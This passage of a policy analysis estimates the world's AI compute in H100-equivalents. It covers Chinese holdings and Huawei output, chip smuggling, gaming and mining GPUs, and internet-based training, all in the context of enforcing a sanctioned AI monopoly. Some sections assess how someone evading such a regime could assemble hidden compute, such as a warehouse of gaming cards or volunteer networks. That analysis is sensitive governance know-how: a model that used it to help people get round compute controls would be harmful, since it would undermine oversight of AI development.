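The Chinese government publishes figures, but they are difficult to convert to H100e. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites an official speech that put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second.) That is 1.6 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 performs about 0.99 petaflops, or half as many if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit reading fits the independent estimates better.

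Much of this hardware may be idle. Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, has estimated that Chinese computing centers use less than 30 percent of their GPU capacity on average, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería a los centros de datos* (2026). The chips may be hard to use, or customers may be scarce. If customers are scarce, a government that wanted to enter a race could assign the idle chips to one developer.

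### Chinese supply in 2026

Huawei's output is growing quickly but is still small compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would amount to about 880,000 H100e, less than 4 percent of the 23 million that Epoch expects from Nvidia.

Memory is the main limit on China's production of AI chips. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, and Chinese factories make little of it. Capacity for logic dies seems less of a problem. SemiAnalysis calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year for Huawei if it used all of its advanced production lines to do so.

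Epoch estimates from the memory available that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026. Half of them use a slower kind of memory that China can make in volume. China can make enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for another 240,000. The remaining 510,000, about a third of the year's production, depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or that smugglers supplied. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

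Exports of Nvidia's H200 could increase China's computing much faster. The US government approved the chip's export to China on December 8, 2025, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). In March 2026, Nvidia's chief executive said the company was restarting production for Chinese customers, as reported in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). However, ChinaTalk left the H200 orders out of its count because they were unconfirmed and their regulatory status seemed unresolved.

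China's share of the world's AI computing depends partly on how many H200s are delivered, for which there is no firm figure. If none arrived, Chinese companies would end 2026 with around 2 million H100e in official holdings. The world total would be near 49 million if the sales growth of the past two years continued, so China's share would fall to about 4 percent. If 3 million H200s were exported to China in 2026, a scenario considered by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), China would have about 5 million H100e, or 10 percent of the world's stock. CFR estimates that Chinese factories could not match a delivery of that size until 2028 or 2029, so in this scenario an American export decision would add more to China's stock than Huawei could.

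### Huawei's Horinger campus

Sales estimates don't show where the chips are, but there is now better information about one large site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, puts Huawei's data center near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts. Epoch AI finds that Horinger has about 7 percent as much computing power as Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world.

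According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the analysts used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units, estimated how much heat they could remove, and inferred the electrical power from that. This gave 286 megawatts for the four buildings with dense cooling, three of which were operating. The substation's capacity of 304 megawatts and the backup generators' 230 megawatts are reasonably consistent with this estimate. The analysts could tell when a building had started running because the fans on its cooling towers appeared blurred.

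The images cannot show the chips inside, so Epoch inferred them from Huawei's sales, allowing for a delay between sale and installation. It estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Epoch also reduced the capacity to 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development zone. If Huawei had filled every rack, the campus would have about 107,000 H100e.

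Local officials report 146,000 petaflops of AI computing for the whole development zone, which has 62 data-center projects at various stages, according to ABC Color. Epoch estimates that Huawei's campus alone has 160,000 petaflops at 8 bits. The figures conflict unless the officials are counting 16-bit operations, in which case Huawei would have a little over half of the zone's capacity. That is plausible, but official petaflop figures are again of little use without the precision.

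Horinger is evidence that a large Chinese cluster is hard to hide from satellites. But it held only about 4 or 5 percent of China's official stock in August 2026, so accounting for most of that stock would require finding many more sites. More large sites are coming. Huawei's campus in Wuhu is expected to reach 151,000 H100e by the end of 2027, and TechNode (2026) reports that the AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. Those chips would add about 80,000 H100e and use up half of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek reportedly intends to run models on them and has no current plan to use them for training.

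### Counting smuggled chips from both ends

Because smugglers do not publish sales figures, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total smuggled twice, once from the places where chips leave the legal market and once from the market where they arrive. Each smuggled chip passes through both, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

The diversion estimate starts with public allegations from 2024 and 2025. Epoch found 12 cases in indictments and news investigations. They range from 6 to about 80,000 chips and total 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e.

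Almost 90 percent of that computing power comes from two cases. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The prosecutors state that $510 million worth reached China and imply that the true amount was at least half of the $2.5 billion. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's own inventory of its sites listed about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but this is unproven, and Epoch's model allows for anything from none to all of them. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, describes Megaspeed's ownership as opaque, with possible ties to China.

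Epoch then makes two corrections that pull in opposite directions:

smuggled total = alleged diversions × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that anyone detected

Epoch uses a median detection rate of 25 percent, based on studies of tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It expects chip smuggling to be detected at a higher rate than drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a chip smuggler can often reconstruct that person's earlier shipments. The diversion estimate has a median of about 530,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

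The detection rate affects the total more than any other input. A median of 530,000 H100e with 25 percent detected implies that about 130,000 H100e of the alleged diversions were real and reached China. Keeping that 130,000 fixed and changing the detection rate gives the following totals.

| Share of smuggling detected | Smuggled total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
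| 80% | 170,000 |

The table has rows for both 60 and 80 percent because Epoch's report gives two different 90 percent intervals for the detection rate, 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a footnote. This discrepancy changes the low end of the estimate by only about 50,000 H100e. Whether the true rate is 10 or 25 percent matters far more, and tax evasion offers little guidance on that.

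The resale estimate depends on what journalists found in China:

smuggled total = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips sold through such sellers

In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors of smuggled chips and the *New York Times* found nearly 100, with typical orders ranging from dozens of chips to a few hundred. Epoch estimates that 38 to 150 sellers operated that year, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips. Epoch assumes that 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, since some buyers arrange their own imports. Multiplying the midpoints and dividing by 0.82 gives about 140,000 chips for 2024. A few very large sellers could raise the total a lot. Epoch raised its upper limit for part of 2025 because the *Financial Times* reported that one company sold almost $400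 million worth of chips in a few months of that year. For 2024 and 2025 together, the resale estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

To combine the two, Epoch repeatedly takes a random value from each distribution and averages them, with more weight on diversion. The result is 660,000 H100e, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is closer to 700,000, despite the greater weight on diversion, because averaging pushes the median up. Both distributions have long tails of very high values, and one high value is enough to raise an average.

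Averaging also narrows the interval, which is harder to justify. The narrowing is reasonable if the errors in the two estimates are independent, but both estimates draw on several of the same cases and news investigations. If Epoch had picked one of the two estimates at random each time instead of averaging them, the interval would have been roughly 200,000 to 2 million.

### How well other estimates agree

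The first serious estimate came from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It gives a median of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk added to that figure 312,000 H100e for 2025, from a similar simulation, for a total of about 452,000.

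| | 2024 chips | 2024 H100e | 2025 chips | 2025 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 140,000 | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

(The CNAS row uses Epoch's rerun of the CNAS model, which is why it differs slightly from the published 140,000.)

The estimates differ partly because the analysts assumed different mixes of smuggled chips. For 2024, CNAS assumed that about two-thirds were from the H100's generation and the rest were mostly A100s, which count for a third as much. Epoch put the H100 generation at 83 percent, and ChinaTalk treated every chip as an H100. For 2025, Epoch assumed that about half were Blackwells, which count for around 2.5 H100e each, and ChinaTalk assumed a smaller share. This explains a little under half of the difference between their 2025 estimates, and the number of chips explains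 the rest.

The estimates are closely related, so their agreement within a factor of 1.5 is less reassuring than it would otherwise be. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch's resale model takes its structure and some of its inputs from CNAS. The estimates also change in response to the same news. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e until the Supermicro case became public, and that case alone raised it by 30 percent.

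Trade statistics are a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $18,000 per H100e, the price in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy around 180,000 H100e. Some of those servers may not have contained restricted chips, but Malaysia is only one possible route, so a total of several hundred thousand H100e seems likely.

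Epoch estimates from customs data that China received about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100e to ChinaTalk's 1.4 million for legal purchases and domestic production gives about 2 million, which is also about 10 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The estimates may agree partly by luck, because the customs data cover a longer period.

### From export controls to a stricter regime

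Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch's median estimate implies that about 5 percent of that computing power had reached China illegally, and its interval implies a share of 2 to 12 percent. If a global control regime lost track of 5 percent of a stock of 40 million H100e, 2 million would be untracked, more than OpenAI used for all purposes at the end of 2025. The true loss could be much smaller or larger, because the export controls differed from a sanctioned project's regime.

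The argument for expecting fewer chips to be lost to smuggling is that little effort went into enforcing the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces them, had a total budget of $191 million in 2025, and its enforcement budget had fallen in real terms while its duties grew. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than double the agency's annual enforcement budget of $55 million. There was also no register of who owned which chip. CNAS proposed that companies notify the agency whenever they export a controlled chip or transfer its ownership, and suggested technical checks on the chips' locations.

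Even a simple register might have exposed a good part of the alleged smuggling. Journalists found the Megaspeed discrepancy by comparing the chips the company had imported with the chips at its sites, and an inspector with records of both could have made the same comparison every month. If most smuggling passes through a few large intermediaries, checking the largest buyers could catch much of it. But that assumption may be wrong, because large schemes are more likely to attract investigators, and the undetected smuggling may consist of many small ones.

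China also did not help enforce the controls. Selling restricted chips is legal there, so sellers can advertise. Enforcement therefore depended almost entirely on border checks in other countries, which have caught little. The United States asked Malaysia in March 2025 to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reports that Malaysian customs officers stopped 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026. At the Supermicro price, that shipment amounted to about 700 H100e. It would take more than 600 seizures of that size to equal Epoch's estimate for 2025.

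One reason to expect a larger loss is that a sanctioned project would create stronger incentives to smuggle and hide chips. Export controls left buyers with legal alternatives, and demand for smuggled chips seems to have depended on whether those were available. When the H20 became unavailable in April 2025, more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips reached China in about three months, and the black market appeared to cool when Washington lifted the restriction. A sanctioned project would remove the legal alternatives everywhere. It would also give owners a reason to hide chips they already had. Export controls provide no evidence of how owners would respond to that, because an American company could legally keep its H100s.

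Epoch's 25 percent is the share of smuggling that is eventually detected, often after the chips have reached their users. Even then, an export agency can punish the exporter and deter others, but a project worried about a hidden cluster would still have to find the chips.

On balance, the episode is better evidence about a regime without China than about one with it. If China stayed out, its companies' own chips would be outside the project anyway, and smuggling would raise the Chinese total by perhaps half. Chinese companies could run the smuggled chips openly in ordinary data centers, though they might struggle to get them repaired because Nvidia would not service them. The most useful measures would then be to slow further supply, including supply of the foreign memory that Huawei still needs.

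If China joined, its police could go after the sellers directly, since they have been advertising openly. In December 2024 the CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They consider the stock figures unreliable, but the police could start with the names on the listings.

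## Consumer graphics cards and former mining hardware

Epoch AI's estimates of the AI chip stock leave out gaming graphics cards. Graphics cards in desktop and laptop PCs add up to about 16 million H100e in late 2026, with a plausible range of 8 to 28 million, compared with roughly 40 million H100e of data-center chips sold by September. The consumer figures are our own calculations from published inputs and are rougher than the data-center estimates.

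Very little of that computing power could be used to train a frontier model, because it is spread across millions of homes with slow internet connections. Someone trying to evade a monopoly would probably get more from a few thousand expensive cards in one warehouse than from a million gaming PCs.

### How many cards are in use

Jon Peddie Research, which tracks the graphics market, estimates that manufacturers shipped 11.2 million desktop cards in the third quarter of 2026 and 44.8 million in all of 2025 (Peddie, 2026, *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*). Quarterly shipments vary considerably. They were 12.7 million in the third quarter of 2021 and 8.1 million in the same quarter of 2024, according to releases posted on TechPowerUp. At an average of 10 million a quarter, manufacturers would ship 160 million cards in four years and 200 million in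 five.

The firm also forecasts the installed base, meaning the cards in use. Its forecast for 2028 rose from 119 million in late 2024 to 163 million by September 2025 (I-Connect007, *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Up 27% QoQ in 2Q25*, 2025), and then to 172 million (Peddie, *Q4’25 PC graphics AIB shipments decreased -4.4% from last quarter*). Its latest forecast is 193 million by 2030 (Peddie, *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*). A range of 120 to 200 million desktop cards, with a midpoint of 160 million, covers nearly all of these forecasts.

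Laptop graphics chips add to the desktop total. IT之家's *JPR 数据：全球 PC GPU 出货量 2026Q3 环比下降 3.6%、同比下降 5.0%* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports shipments of 72.8 million PC graphics processors of every kind in the third quarter of 2026. IT之家's *JPR 数据：全球 PC 客户端 CPU 出货量 2026Q3 同比 -6.5%、环比 -3.4%* (2026) gives a figure of 54.9 million for integrated graphics, which share a chip with the PC's main processor and are of little use for AI. Subtracting those and the 11.2 million desktop cards leaves about 6.7 million laptop graphics chips, or 0.6 for every desktop card.

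### How much each card counts for

NVIDIA's white paper on its latest gaming cards lists peak speeds for three generations, which convert to H100e as follows.

| Card | Dense 8-bit speed (trillion per second) | H100e | Memory (GB) | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3070 | 162.5 | 0.08 | 8 | 220 |
| RTX 3080 | 238.1 | 0.12 | 10 | 320 |
| RTX 3090 | 284.7 | 0.14 | 24 | 350 |
| RTX 4070 | 233.2 | 0.12 | 12 | 200 |
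| RTX 4090 | 660.6 | 0.33 | 24 | 450 |
| RTX 5070 | 246.9 | 0.12 | 12 | 250 |
| RTX 5080 | 450.2 | 0.23 | 16 | 360 |
| RTX 5090 | 838 | 0.42 | 32 | 575 |

The best evidence on which cards people own is a monthly survey of PCs by Valve, whose Steam store sells PC games. TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 5070 is now the third most popular desktop gaming GPU* lists the survey's 30 most common graphics chips in July 2026. Desktop cards on that list were in 48.7 percent of the surveyed PCs and fall into the following groups.

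| Desktop cards in Steam's top 30 | Share of surveyed PCs | H100e per card |
|---|---|---|
| Eight RTX models that NVIDIA's paper rates (3070 to 5080) | 14.1% | 0.136 |
| Other cards with circuits for AI arithmetic, such as the RTX 3060 | 26.1% | 0.07 (assumed) |
| Older cards without such circuits | 8.6% | 0 |

The 0.07 figure is an assumption, because the paper doesn't rate the cheaper cards. It is about two-thirds of the average for the RTX 3070, 4070 and 5070. The weighted average for the whole list is just under 0.08 H100e per card.

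That average could be too low because the list leaves out the RTX 4090 and 5090, which have much more computing power than a typical card but were each in fewer than 0.76 percent of PCs. It could also be too high, since people who play games on Steam probably own better cards than other desktop PC owners. The estimate below therefore uses a range of 0.06 to 0.10.

There are 0.6 laptop chips for every desktop card judging by shipments, but only 0.2 judging by the Steam list. Laptop chips run at lower power than desktop cards with the same name, so each should count for less.

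| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop cards in use (millions) | 120 | 160 | 200 |
| H100e per desktop card | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Laptop chips in use (millions) | 24 | 64 | 120 |
| H100e per laptop chip | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| **Total (million H100e)** | **8** | **16** | **28** |

The central estimate of the total is about 40 percent of the computing power of all data-center chips sold by September 2026, with a range of 20 to 70 percent. The ratio must have been much higher a few years ago. At the end of 2024, the world had bought fewer than 7 million H100e of data-center chips, and its gaming cards may well have totaled more than that.

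The consumer stock is quickly falling behind data-center hardware. If each of the 44.8 million desktop cards shipped in 2025 counted as 0.1 H100e, they added about 4.5 million H100e, compared with about 13 million from data-center sales. Card shipments may also shrink, and Peddie forecasts 33.6 million in 2028. This is partly because AI data centers have taken a growing share of the world's memory production, which has made graphics cards more expensive (Peddie 2026, *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*). Manufacturers may respond by limiting the memory on each card, and memory is what gaming cards most lack for AI work.

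### The cards that mined Ethereum

"Mining hardware" can mean graphics cards, Bitcoin machines, or the mining sites themselves, with their buildings and grid connections. Of the two kinds of machine, only graphics cards can run AI. They mostly mined Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency. Miners competed to solve a puzzle by making huge numbers of guesses, called hashes, and the network paid the winners. Ethereum abandoned this system in September 2022, which immediately ended the cards' main source of income.

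The number of cards follows from the network's total guessing speed, or hash rate, which was roughly 900 trillion a second just before the change:

cards = hash rate × (1 − share from specialized machines) ÷ hash rate per card

Ethereum's puzzle was designed to depend on memory speed. Each guess required reading about 8 kilobytes from memory, and an RTX 3070 reads 448 gigabytes a second, so it could make about 55 million guesses a second. Miners usually sped up the memory a little and got about 60 million. If specialized machines supplied 20 percent of the hash rate and every card was an RTX 3070, the network had 12 million cards.

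Many cards were older than that. The RX 580, a common AMD card from 2017, made about 30 million mining guesses a second but has no circuits for AI arithmetic, so it counts for almost nothing in H100e. The shares in the next table are guesses, because nobody had to register a mining card.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash rate from specialized machines | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Remaining hash rate from old cards | 50% | 25% | 0% |
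| Newer cards (millions) | 5.3 | 9 | 13.5 |
| **Total (million H100e)** | **0.4** | **0.7** | **1.1** |

Even the high figure is small next to 16 million, and most of it is probably already included there. Many miners sold their cards to gamers after the change. The installed base and the Steam survey already include those cards, so adding them again would double-count them. Some cards moved to other coins, chiefly Ethereum Classic, which uses nearly the same puzzle, but those coins paid far too little to keep all the cards mining. Others went to services that rent out graphics cards for AI and 3D rendering.

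Only former mining cards that never went back into ordinary PCs should be counted separately. If a third of the cards never did, they would add about 0.25 million H100e, which is well within the error of the consumer estimate. By late 2026 the newer cards are four to six years old, and they ran day and night for part of that time, so a fair number have presumably failed.

### Bitcoin machines and mining sites

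Bitcoin mining machines use chips that can compute only one function, SHA-256. These chips cannot multiply a model's weights, so their H100e is zero, and no software update will change that. The mining sites could still be useful for AI, because an AI data center needs a large electrical connection, which can take years to get, and Bitcoin miners already have many of them.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) includes figures that give a rough idea of the size. The Bitcoin network was making 943 million trillion guesses a second, and a modern fleet uses 15 joules per trillion:

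943 million × 15 joules per second ≈ 14 gigawatts

Older machines use more energy per guess, so the true figure is likely higher. At the roughly 1,210 H100e per megawatt of Nvidia's GB200 systems, 14 gigawatts could power about 17 million H100e, or fewer after accounting for cooling. That is close to the total running worldwide at the end of 2025. But the sites have no AI chips, and anyone who wanted to use them for AI would have to buy chips from the same few suppliers as everyone else.

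Several mining companies have taken this route. Core Scientific, an American Bitcoin miner that had gone through bankruptcy, agreed in 2024 to host chips for CoreWeave, which began as an Ethereum miner. The contracts grew to about 590 megawatts. Another miner, IREN, signed a $9.7 billion contract in November 2025 to supply Microsoft with AI computing. Conversion takes much more than new machines, because AI servers need powerful cooling, fast networks and a steady power supply. A Bitcoin site can be a shed with large fans and no backup power, since a miner loses only a little income when the electricity goes off.

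Core Scientific's 590 megawatts would power about 0.7 million H100e, at 1,100 to 1,200 H100e per megawatt. The data-center total already includes CoreWeave's chips there, so converted mining sites add nothing to the outside stock. They matter to a sanctioned project mainly as places where someone could install chips obtained elsewhere.

### Why the nominal total is misleading

For training, the consumer total should first be halved, from a central estimate of 16 million H100e to about 8 million. When a chip multiplies many pairs of numbers, it adds the products to a running total, and training usually needs that total in 32-bit precision. An H100 can do this at full speed, but the RTX 40 and 50 series drop to half their 8-bit speed, so an RTX 5090 falls from 0.42 to 0.21 H100e. The RTX 30 series has no 8-bit floating-point format and has to train at 16 bits, with about the same loss.

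Memory is a subtler problem. About 12 RTX 3070s match one H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. Together they have more memory than the H100 (97 gigabytes against 80) and read it faster (5.5 terabytes a second against 3.35), but that memory is split across 12 separate cards. DeepSeek v3, a large open-weight model with 671 billion weights, needs 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight. Holding it takes nine H100s, 21 RTX 5090s or 84 RTX 3070s, not counting the memory needed for the calculation itself. Training needs several times more memory, because the chips also have to store the corrections to the weights.

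Most people's cards are closer to the RTX 3070 than the RTX 5090. In November 2026, 35 percent of PCs in the Steam survey had 8 GB of graphics memory, 21 percent had 12 GB, 17 percent had 16 GB and only 2.3 percent had 24 GB, according to IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026).

These shares may be unreliable. In the survey, the 8-gigabyte group grew by 8 percentage points in a month, while the 24-gigabyte group fell from 5.4 to 2.3 percent. A fault in the survey is a more likely cause than the spread of new mainstream cards, which is IT之家's explanation. Manufacturers ship fewer than 4 million desktop cards a month, about 2 percent of those in use, which is too few to explain the changes. PC Gamer's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam Hardware Survey findings* reports that Valve admitted earlier in 2026 that it had misreported the memory on some cards.

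Gaming cards also use more electricity than an H100 for the same amount of computing. An RTX 3070 draws 220 watts and provides 0.08 H100e, which is about 2,700 watts per H100e, while an H100 draws 700. The RTX 5090 draws about 1,360 watts per H100e. If 160 million cards ran at 200 watts each, they would draw 32 gigawatts, not counting the rest of each PC, and their owners would pay household prices for that electricity.

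A project that wanted to use these cards would need millions of owners to install software, leave their computers on and give up their graphics cards for weeks. Machines would drop out whenever somebody wanted to play a game. The most successful attempt so far is Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulates proteins for medical research. Epoch puts its peak at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. An RTX 3070 performs 20.3 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so matching that peak would take about 120,000 of them, which is less than 0.1 percent of 160 million desktop cards.

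The owner of a single card can still run a small model without anyone else's help. A card with 8 gigabytes can hold a model of several billion weights at 8 bits per weight, or about twice as many at 4 bits. For this use, the number of cards matters more than their combined speed.

### Training over the internet

Pooling scattered chips is difficult because ordinary training runs need fast links between chips. Each group of chips uses its own portion of the data to calculate how the weights should change, and all the groups combine their results several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Internet connections are perhaps 100 to 1,000 times slower than the links inside a data center, based on figures in Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms*.

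Epoch works through an example. DeepSeek v3's training involved about 235,000 updates. A typical home connection uploads 60 megabits a second, so sending and receiving one full update for 671 billion weights at 32 bits each would take about 8 days:

235,000 updates × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a training method in which participants exchange data less often. Each participant starts with the same copy of the model, trains it alone for up to 500 steps, and then sends the others only the total change in its weights. The participants average these changes, apply the result to the shared model, and start again. This reduces the data sent by a factor of up to 500, with only a small loss in quality.

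Later methods reduce the traffic further. Participants can send each change as a 4-bit number instead of a 32-bit one, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round. A version called Streaming DiLoCo sends different parts of the model at different times, so that computers can keep calculating while they communicate. When the company Prime Intellect trained its model INTELLECT-1 over the internet in 2024, participants worked alone for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging results. Epoch estimates that doing most of this exchange during the calculation would allow a model twice as large.

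DiLoCo has two weaknesses that matter for gaming PCs. Each participant has to hold the whole model, which excludes a card with 8 gigabytes from training anything large. The method also gets less efficient as participants join. Going from one to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power, a factor of 1.5. If the loss continues at that rate,

extra computation needed = 1.5^(log₈ *n*)

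for *n* participants. That gives a factor of 6 for 10,000 participants and 15 for a million. Nobody has tested the method at anything like a million, so the second figure is only an indication.

Another family of methods splits the model itself, so that each participant holds only a few of its layers and passes intermediate results to the next. This suits gaming cards much better. Communication also becomes a smaller share of the work as models grow, because doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data to send but quadruples the calculation. Pluralis Research, which is developing the approach commercially, reported a compression method that shrinks the intermediate results by up to 100 times. It has used a volunteer network to train a model of 7.5 billion weights, about a ninetieth the size of DeepSeek v3.

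Reinforcement learning may be the easiest kind of training to spread across separate computers. Developers use it to improve a finished model's reasoning. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts takes much of the computing power, and separate computers can do it using slightly outdated copies of the model. Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines this way for INTELLECT-2, to improve a model with 32 billion weights. The machines that generated the attempts used four times as much computing power as those that did the training. But a model of that size needs 32 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits per weight, more than nearly any home graphics card has. For INTELLECT-3, the larger successor, the company went back to training at a single site.

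### How far internet training trails the frontier

According to Epoch, the largest models trained from scratch over the internet by the end of 2025 used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4, used about 1,000 times more. The biggest active network Epoch found, Covenant AI's Templar, delivered 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about as much as 1,500 H100s running at 30 percent of their peak. A leading data center delivered about 300 times more.

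At that speed, Templar would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the training limit in both the MAGIC proposal and the draft treaty, in about 13 days. So a strict ban would already have to cover networks that train models over the internet, even though they are far behind the frontier. It might not have to cover homes, because many of the machines in these networks are ordinary AI servers. INTELLECT-1, for example, ran mainly on rented H100s.

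The computing used for training over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier training. If both trends had held through 2026, the largest internet run would now be about 10²⁵ FLOP, and the gap with frontier runs would have narrowed from 1,000-fold to 250-fold. Templar at its late-2025 size would have needed about five months for a run that large. Such a run is possible, but spare chips were hard to get in 2026, and rental prices had already risen about 30 percent by May.

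Epoch doubts that the growth can continue until internet training catches up, which would take about five and a half years on these trends. It considers the technical problems solvable and sees the supply of computing power as the real limit. A network with folding@home's peak speed could perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, comparable to GPT-4's training. A network worth as much as Bitcoin's equipment, about $30 billion, could perform 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for a frontier model in 2025. However, more than 60 percent of that $30 billion is in Bitcoin machines, which would be useless for AI training, so somebody would have to spend a similar sum on AI chips.

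Epoch concludes from these two cases that internet training runs could grow by another 50 to 5,000 times, and that the current pace could last three to six years. Three to six years seems too long, because at 20 times a year, runs would grow 50-fold in 1.3 years and 5,000-fold in 2.8. Growth would therefore have to slow by late 2028, which makes Epoch's main conclusion, that internet training won't reach the frontier this decade, seem somewhat more likely.

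However, if a sanctioned project absorbed or shut down the large data centers outside its control, internet networks would no longer be competing with well-funded rivals for second place. People who now rent a cluster would also have a reason to join a network. The frontier would keep advancing only as long as the project did, so a pause would give the networks time to catch up.

Large companies also spread training over several sites, but this has little to do with training on home computers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats the two as separate problems for governments. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centers first. The sites would be large data centers connected by dedicated fiber-optic links, and about as conspicuous as one very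 large data center.

### A million homes or one warehouse

If 1 percent of all consumer cards, more than 2 million machines, joined a training network, their nominal total would be 160,000 H100e, or 80,000 at training precision. DiLoCo's loss of efficiency, extrapolated to that many participants, would reduce this by a factor of about 17, to the equivalent of fewer than 5,000 well-connected H100s. At 30 percent of peak speed, those would need more than six years to complete a run 1,000 times larger than the biggest internet runs of 2025. This estimate is generous, because it assumes that every card could hold its share of the model. The organizers would also have to publicly recruit more than ten times as much hardware as folding@home did, for a project that governments had banned.

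One owner with 10,000 RTX 5090s would be in a much better position and could connect them with ordinary data-center networking equipment. The cards would nominally total 4,200 H100e and draw 5.75 megawatts, somewhat less than CoreWeave's whole fleet at the end of 2022. They would cost $20 million at their 2025 launch price of $1,999 each, though prices have risen since.

The warehouse would still be worse than a proper cluster because an RTX 5090 exchanges data with its neighbors through the computer's standard expansion slot, at about a seventh of the speed of the H100's dedicated links, so the cards would spend more time waiting for data. At training precision and 30 percent of peak speed, they would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine days. If the slow links reduced them to 10 percent of peak speed, the same work would take four weeks. DeepSeek v3 took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so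 training it in the warehouse would take between one and three months. A run on the scale of Grok 4 would take 15 years even at 30 percent of peak speed.

A former Ethereum farm would be a much weaker starting point. Ten thousand RTX 3070s would need more than three months to perform 10²⁴ FLOP at 30 percent of their 16-bit speed, and they probably wouldn't reach 30 percent. Mining needs almost no communication, so miners often attached each card to the computer through the narrowest possible connection. The owner would have to replace most of the equipment around the cards before training anything large.

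There are enough expensive cards for many such warehouses. If fewer than 0.76 percent of surveyed PCs had an RTX 5090 and at least 48.7 percent had a desktop card, the RTX 5090 made up less than 1.6 percent of desktop cards. That allows for up to 2.5 million RTX 5090s, or about 1 million H100e. Cards with 24 gigabytes could add another 2.5 million H100e if all of them were RTX 4090s, but some are other models. Most of these cards are presumably in the PCs of gamers and professionals, and the Steam survey would not count any that are already in warehouses.

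Registering or recalling every gaming card would be a huge undertaking, but a project might not need to, because large clusters could be detected in other ways. Ten thousand cards in one building need an industrial power supply and a bulk purchase. But a small office could run a hundred cards without either, and those could still fine-tune a model someone else had trained.

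## How much of the outside stock could be located

The United States and its allies could probably locate more than 80 percent of the world's AI computing power with little investigation, because a few companies hold most of it in very large buildings. The remainder would be much harder to find, and it would make up most of the outside stock if a sanctioned project had already taken over the largest companies' chips.

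Locating a chip means finding out both where it is and who holds it. Most search methods reveal only one of these, so a government would have to combine several methods.

### Electricity and the size of a cluster

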